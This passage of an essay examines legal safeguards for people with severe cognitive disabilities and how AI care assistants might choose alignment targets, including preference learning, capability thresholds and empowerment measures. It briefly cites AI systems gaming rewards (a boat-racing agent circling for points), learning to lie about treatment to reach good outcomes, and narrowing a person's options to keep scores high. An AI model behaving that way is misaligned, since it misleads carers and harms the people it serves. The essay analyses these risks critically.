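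Other laws still provide some protection. AR's council proposed an advocate for twelve months and quarterly reviews of his contact with his parents, out of concern for his right to family life under Article 8 of the Convention. Councils also keep their ordinary duties to people who receive care. A council that takes these duties seriously may do nearly as much as the old safeguards did, but people whose council doesn't take them seriously are the ones who most need a check.

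### People who show nothing

In 2026 the justices hardly needed the idea of consent for people who can neither leave nor want to. They began from Lady Hale's premise that liberty means the same for everyone, but drew the opposite conclusion. Kelly and colleagues quote their definition of physical liberty as including "the freedom to go where one pleases". On their view, nobody is preventing a woman from leaving if she is unconscious, or so profoundly disabled that she can neither think of leaving nor physically leave. The justices approved an earlier decision about a profoundly disabled 12-year-old girl who was constantly supervised but could not form a wish to leave. They also suggested that when someone cannot express any view, the person with authority to decide for her might in some cases supply it, although none of the parties had asked for this.

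The reasoning has some force. A locked door does not deprive a woman of anything if she cannot move and has no idea of anywhere else. If Sesha lived in England, she would quite possibly fall outside Article 5 on this ground, whether she loved her home or hated it.

Lady Hale had given the example of a disabled person kept in a cupboard under the stairs, who may not realise that there is any other way to live. The present court could agree that the locked door deprives him of his liberty if he can walk. If he cannot walk or form a wish to leave, it would have to say that the cupboard violates some other right, such as the right not to suffer inhuman treatment. The cupboard surely does violate that right, but someone has to find him before it can be enforced, and the old safeguards were valuable because they sent people to check.

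It is also hard to tell whether a silent man has wishes that staff cannot read or is incapable of wanting to leave, because his silence looks the same in both cases. If staff seriously doubt what he wants, they are not allowed to infer that he consents. If they decide that he is incapable of wanting to leave, and he cannot leave by himself, he probably falls outside Article 5. Lancioni's participants could work switches, although staff had described them as passive. Carers who are bad at reading a man, or have never offered him a switch, are more likely to conclude that he has no wishes, and so to remove the visitor who might have shown them that he does. It would be safer to treat silence as grounds for doubt until someone has tried seriously, and for some time, to find out what he wants.

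Parliament could also stop making the check depend on the meaning of "liberty" and instead require a short independent visit, perhaps once a year, to every adult who relies on others to decide where she lives and cannot effectively complain. Lady Hale thought the checks could be simpler than the existing ones, and the justices who overruled her objected only to securing them by widening the definition of a deprivation of liberty. Courts could then accept MIG's happiness as showing that nobody was imprisoning her, while an independent visitor would still check whether she was happy.

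## What an AI system acting for such a person should aim at

An AI system in the home of a woman with severe cognitive disabilities could record how she responds throughout the day, suggest activities and help her carers choose between services. Its developers would have to choose its alignment target, meaning what it should serve, such as a person's instructions, preferences or well-being. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives one common definition, on which an AI is aligned if it "does that which we want it to do". Sesha is not obviously part of that "we", since she cannot tell anyone what she wants a machine to do.

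Alignment researchers have mostly had in mind users who can type a request and judge the answer. London and Heidari (2023) mention profound disability in a footnote to *Beneficent Intelligence*, and *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) concerns disabled users, though not people with severe cognitive disabilities. Applying the other proposals to Sesha extends them to a case they were not designed for.

### Learning from ratings

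Developers turned to preferences largely because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to define one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two of a model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score highly.

*Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's assistants, to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. About 40 people, mostly English speakers, supplied the ratings, and the developers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by their models. Hiring more raters would add other languages and countries, but Sesha still could not take part, because she cannot read two answers and choose between them.

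Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the assumption about choice that most often lies behind such training. The probability that someone chooses option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is how much she expects to value the option and β is how reliably her choices follow her values. Suppose a woman who does not speak presses each of two switches half the time. The formula fits if she values the results equally. It fits just as well if she values one of them far more but does not understand what the switches do, so that β is zero. A program that assumes everyone chooses equally reliably will record her as indifferent, and she will have no more influence on the outcome than Dee, the silent resident, had on the choice of a minibus.

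### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets. The last column of the table extends his list to Sesha.

| Target | What the system does | What it would have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Nothing |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | Nothing |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Her smiles, and what she reaches for or turns from |
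| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | An imagined woman very unlike her |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Evidence about her, and a view of what is good for people |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | The moral beliefs of other people |

Gabriel finds fault with each target. Following instructions literally often defeats their purpose, as when an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour because many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about rare situations such as emergencies. He adds that preferences can be harmful or adaptive. Informed preferences are meant to correct a person's actual ones, but he objects that observing the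 person cannot show what the correction should be.

He sees more merit in aiming at interests. People agree fairly widely that health, shelter and relationships are part of a good life, and he mentions capability measures with approval. But a list of interests is not enough to decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He therefore prefers moral principles, which can combine some direction by the user with objective limits, and he looks for a fair way for people who disagree to choose them.

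Tan and colleagues also reject preferences as the target, arguing that they change, depend on context and leave out much of what people value. They think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the standards should negotiate and agree on them.

Sesha has a stake in the standards but cannot negotiate them, so Nussbaum's objection to the social contract applies again. The same answer holds, because the people who choose the standards need not be the only people the standards protect. A role also suits Sesha better than any target that depends on her instructions, because we know roughly what a good support worker does for a woman who gives none. But the customs of a role can be bad. The staff who hosed down naked men in a state institution around 1960 were probably doing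 their jobs as they had been taught.

### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari base their target on capabilities and state it formally. They restrict the model, for simplicity, to adults who are competent to make their own decisions. A person's resources, her own characteristics and the society around her determine Q, the set of lives open to her, with each life described by what she does and is in it. Some of these lives reach the threshold for every basic capability:

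Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ},

where b is a life, r(b) gives her level of each capability in that life, and θ gives the thresholds. Her considered values also pick out M, the lives in Q that no other available life beats.

An AI system must not empty Q*, and it must not remove a life from M unless it leaves the person another that is at least as good by her own values. A benefit is weak if it only adds to what she can do in some way she likes. It is meaningful, and counts as assistance, if it improves Q* or M.

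One of their examples of a weak benefit is a smart speaker that lets people play music without finding their phones. For Sesha, a device that let her start her own music might matter more than almost anything else a machine could do. M cannot reflect this benefit because M depends on a considered plan of life, which she does not have, but Q* could reflect it if the device gave her more play or more control over her surroundings.

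But if the thresholds are the same for everyone and include practical reason, Sesha's Q* is already empty, so a rule against emptying it does not protect her. London and Heidari address this in two footnotes. One requires that an interaction not set back such a person's basic capabilities any further. The other lets thresholds vary with a person's characteristics when she has "such profound disability" that she could not reach some of them. Nussbaum rejects varying the threshold, and officials might use a personal threshold to justify exclusions like John Watson's from school. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) stays closer to Nussbaum, treating her list of capabilities as one that people may add to but not take from.

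The footnote about not making things worse is the more useful of the two, but its standard is too low, because a system that left Sesha as isolated as it found her would meet it. The definition of assistance is more helpful. It counts lifting someone over a threshold as the most significant kind of benefit, and a designer could extend it to count anything that narrows a gap.

London and Heidari also allow some paternalism. You may drag a distracted friend off the wrong train if you know where he wants to go, he has missed a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and you do him no disproportionate harm. Nobody can meet the first condition for Sesha, because she has no considered values to consult about her seizure medicine. For people who cannot decide for themselves, London and Heidari rely on substituted judgment. They cite the Kentucky kidney transplant among other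 cases, but offer Sesha's surrogates no new guidance.

### Giving people more power

Some recent proposals try to do without knowledge of what a person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains language-model agents to increase a user's influence over what happens next, and treats that influence as a stand-in for whatever the user would reward. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from the capability approach and measure power by the goals a person could attain. With their suggested setting, a person's power in bits is

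I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where C(g) is the chance that she would attain goal g if she had it, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all the goals she might have.

Squaring the probability that each option works favors reliable options. If we count only what a woman can start with her switches and ignore delay, two switches that always work give her log₂ 2, or 1 bit, while four that each work half the time give her log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

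When Heitzig and Potham add up power across people, they give most weight to whoever has least. Suppose Sesha has 1 bit of power and her carer has 5. With the weighting parameter set to 1, an extra bit raises the total by about 0.92 if it goes to Sesha and about 0.04 if it goes to the carer.

This target fits the modest kind of control that Sesha can have. It would give a system reason to provide her with switches, keep them working and wait for her to use them. But the measure treats all possible goals alike, so a switch that sounds a buzzer adds as much power as one that plays the song she loves. A designer could leave out the buzzer only by knowing what she likes. The system also needs a model of how she would act if she had a particular goal, which her carers have been trying to work out for decades.

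Helping one person can also reduce another's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants in small grid worlds where boxes could block the way. Each assistant served one user while a bystander pursued its own goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than it did with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds. This share varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same.

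Nobody in those worlds has a disability, but the same situation could easily arise in a care home, with the carer as user and Sesha as bystander. An assistant that helped the carer get through breakfast faster might remove the pause in which Sesha opens her mouth for the spoon or keeps it shut. Yang and colleagues' measure would register that loss if she had previously had some influence over the meal. If nobody had ever waited for her, she would have no influence to lose, and the assistant would appear harmless by that measure.

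### What the laboratories' rules provide

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes principals, on whose behalf a model acts and whose instructions carry weight, from others whose interests carry weight. Under it, the model should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview" and attend to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

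If a carer asks such a model to plan Sesha's week, the carer is the principal and Sesha is a third party. Sesha's interests count, but the autonomy the model respects is the carer's, and it is unclear how much of Sesha's week falls within the carer's own purview. On the most sensible reading, the carer has the authority of someone acting for another person, and Sesha's interests limit that authority. Askell and Carlsmith note that some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the document, so a developer of a care assistant might well need to write this down separately.

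OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to empower users and developers and to prevent serious harm "to users or others". When these aims conflict, the model follows a chain of command, which OpenAI has described as an order of priority among instructions from the company, the developer and the user. Sesha gives no instructions. The rule against serious harm covers her, but most of what makes her days better or worse, such as whether anyone puts on a record, falls well short of serious harm.

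OpenAI has already announced separate principles for one group, users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that teenagers' developmental needs differ from adults' (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Any separate rules for people with intellectual disabilities who are adults would need to be written for adults. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* reports that language models talk down to users who mention a disability. It recommends that developers distinguish making a text accessible from making it less demanding, and involve disabled experts as designers and evaluators. A special mode triggered by the word "Down's" could make a model talk down to Jamie Bérubé, who can say perfectly well what he wants.

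### Two day programmes

Grace is a hypothetical 34-year-old woman who does not speak. Her council will pay for her to attend a day programme, either in a quiet music room or with a larger group centred on a warm pool. She has spent several trial days at each. An AI assistant will recommend one to her mother, who will decide.

The assistant could go by observed preference, which favours the music room over the pool. Observers marked Grace as pleased in 60 per cent of intervals in the music room and displeased in 10 per cent, a net score of 50. At the pool the figures were 45 and 15, a net score of 30.

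It could also use ratings from a physiotherapist and people who know Grace. They rate, out of 10, how she would fare at each programme on four of the matters that Nussbaum's list covers. We can compare the ratings with thresholds and add up the shortfalls, or treat the four matters as goods and add up the weighted scores.

| | Threshold | Weight | Music room | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
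| Play and enjoyment | 5 | 0.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Relationships | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| Control over what happens | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total shortfall | | | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted score | | | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The pool has the smaller shortfall, but the music room has the higher weighted score. Both methods use the same ratings, and they disagree only because the weighted list lets the 8 for enjoyment make up for poor health, while counting shortfalls does not. Nussbaum, who accepts no trade-offs between capabilities, would say that both programmes fail.

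Errors affect the three methods differently. Suppose observers at both programmes confuse pleasure with displeasure in a tenth of the intervals that show either. The net scores fall to 40 and 24, and the music room's is still higher. A mistake confined to one programme is much more dangerous. If a sixth of Grace's apparent smiles in the music room were really grimaces at the cymbals, its score would fall from 50 to 30 and the two programmes would tie.

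The same misreading could also distort the weighted scores. If Grace's enjoyment of the music room should score 7 instead of 8, the options tie at 5.0. They also tie, at 4.9, if we move a tenth of the total weight from enjoyment to health. It is hard to imagine evidence that would rule out so small a change.

The cymbals do not change the result of the shortfall method, because enjoyment in the music room stays above 5. The result does depend on the physiotherapist's assessment and on the threshold. If the pool is closed for repairs so often that Grace's health there deserves a 3, both programmes have a shortfall of 4. Lowering Grace's personal threshold for health from 5 to 3, as London and Heidari's model might permit, leaves each with a shortfall of 2.

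An assistant that reported only "music room, 5.4" would hide all this from Grace's mother. It would help her more by explaining that the recommendation depends on whether Grace was smiling or wincing, and that another morning without the cymbals might settle which it was.

### For and against replacing stated preferences

The best reason to use a target other than stated preferences is to avoid neglecting people who state none. If only statements count, Grace's score is blank, as Dee's was. A target that includes health also gives Grace some protection against being misread, because a physiotherapist can measure how far her knee bends without interpreting her face.

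The assistant could aim to satisfy the preferences it observes, but it can also influence them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so satisfying them doesn't show whether a system respects people or has shaped what they want. This matters more for Grace than for most users, because an assistant that plans her week largely controls what she gets to try. It could keep its score high by playing the same ten songs every day and never scheduling a swim in case she disliked it. This could happen without anyone intending it, because familiar songs are the ones it can most safely predict she will like.

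The usual objection to replacing people's stated preferences is paternalism, and for Jamie it is decisive in most cases. London and Heidari describe someone who installs a monitoring device for an older adult who would rather have privacy, because he values her safety more than she does. The danger for Grace, who has no stated preferences, is that a theory of her good will override her likes and dislikes, as when staff keep taking her to the pool because it scores well and treat her screams as a matter for training.

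Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe a subtler form of paternalism. A system rewarded only for good outcomes may learn to lie when lying produces them, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. They conclude that honesty must limit how a system pursues its objective, even when a lie would produce better results. Grace cannot follow what an assistant tells her, but an assistant whose target was her health might overstate the dangers of the music room to her mother.

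People also disagree about what belongs on a list of goods and how much each item should count. Heitzig and Potham say that a drawback of London and Heidari's approach is the difficulty of compiling a list of basic capabilities. People disagree less about what makes a life go very badly than about what makes it go very well. Hardly anyone thinks that untreated pain or years without company are acceptable, but reasonable people could argue indefinitely over whether enjoyment should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.3. This is a reason to keep an official list short, to set its thresholds low enough for people to agree on them, and to be wary of any target that depends on exact weights.

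The objection most specific to AI is that one error can be repeated in thousands of homes. Suppose that 1,000 people like Grace each have a different carer, and carers misread 20 per cent of them. The 200 mistakes will vary, and a sister or a relief worker may notice some of them. Now suppose that a single model misreads only 10 per cent. If it fails on one expression, such as a grimace that looks like a grin, all 100 people it misreads will make that face. Moving to another home will not help them if that home uses the same model.

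The model still makes half as many mistakes, which is a considerable advantage. Once somebody finds the fault, the developer can also correct it for all 100 people at once, which nobody could do with 200 carers. But the people it affects cannot complain, so somebody else has to find it. A developer could look for such faults by testing the model separately on people whose expressions are unusual.

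### A floor, with preferences above it

A mixed target might guarantee Grace certain things and let her preferences decide the rest. Writing p(a) for her observed preference for option a, the assistant would

choose the a with the highest p(a), subject to c_i(a) ≥ t_i for every capability i.

Kazeev and Phan also propose a floor, but theirs consists of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They want AI systems to aim at competence within those limits, with room above the floor for people's differing values. They do not list what makes a life go well, and their main argument does not discuss cognitive disability. Extended to Grace, their floor would forbid an assistant to lie about her or break the law on her behalf. It would not establish what the assistant should achieve for her, because they let the user's goal determine what counts as success. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for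 human flourishing as an aim, comes closer to what she needs. It also reports the criticism that preference-based methods cannot distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

A floor made of capabilities rules out both of Grace's options. The music room fails on health, relationships and control, and the pool fails on control. In Kazeev and Phan's scheme, a system that cannot satisfy its constraints declines the request. Declining is reasonable when someone asks for a forged reference, but Grace has to spend Monday somewhere, and if the assistant declines she may spend it at home in front of the television.

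It would be better to use the floor to change the options. Suppose the council adds a weekly pool session to the music programme, which raises Grace's health to 5. Staff also fit a switch that lets her start and stop the music, and invite a woman she likes sitting with, which raises control and relationships to 5. Grace then reaches all four thresholds and keeps the programme she seems to prefer. Using the floor this way places demands on the council and the staff, whereas using it only to rule out options would mainly restrict Grace, who would lose her music because nobody had arranged any exercise.

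The council may refuse to pay, just as the Court of Protection may find that nobody will fund the home a person wants. The assistant should then report the shortfall to Grace's mother and the council, separately from any recommendation, so that the council cannot use a good overall score to excuse it. Grace will not attain the capability of practical reason whatever anyone spends, so the floor for it should require a certain amount of support, such as chances to choose and a surrogate who knows her.

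### People who can correct the system

Grace's mother should make the decision, and she should be able to overrule the assistant and see the basis for its advice. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI over its other values, because training is imperfect and a model may have mistaken views or harmful values without anyone having noticed. They are discussing oversight of AI systems in general, but their reason for accepting human correction extends easily to an assistant that has misread Grace's expression.

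OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* holds that people should be able to understand how AI treats them and to question it if it seems unfair. Grace can do neither, so somebody needs the standing to do both for her. Her mother is the obvious person, but she may be wrong about Grace. Suppose she is convinced that Grace hates crowds and corrects the assistant whenever it suggests a busy place. If the assistant learns from her corrections, after a year it will have stopped suggesting busy places altogether.

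Two precautions would reduce this risk. The assistant should keep its record of what happened separate from what anyone said about it, so that a new carer or an independent advocate can watch the film of Grace at a street market and judge for themselves. It should also state in advance some predictions that Grace's behaviour could prove wrong. If it predicts, on her mother's word, that Grace will be distressed at the market within ten minutes, and she spends an hour there laughing at the pigeons, her behaviour shows that both the assistant and her mother were wrong.

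Grace may also have a view about the assistant itself. It would film her for much of the day, and the director who moved Sesha's bedroom would surely have asked whether the camera needed to be on while staff were dressing Grace. If she pushes the tablet away whenever its recorded voice starts, that may be as clear an objection as she can make. Her carers should switch it off and see whether her mornings improve.
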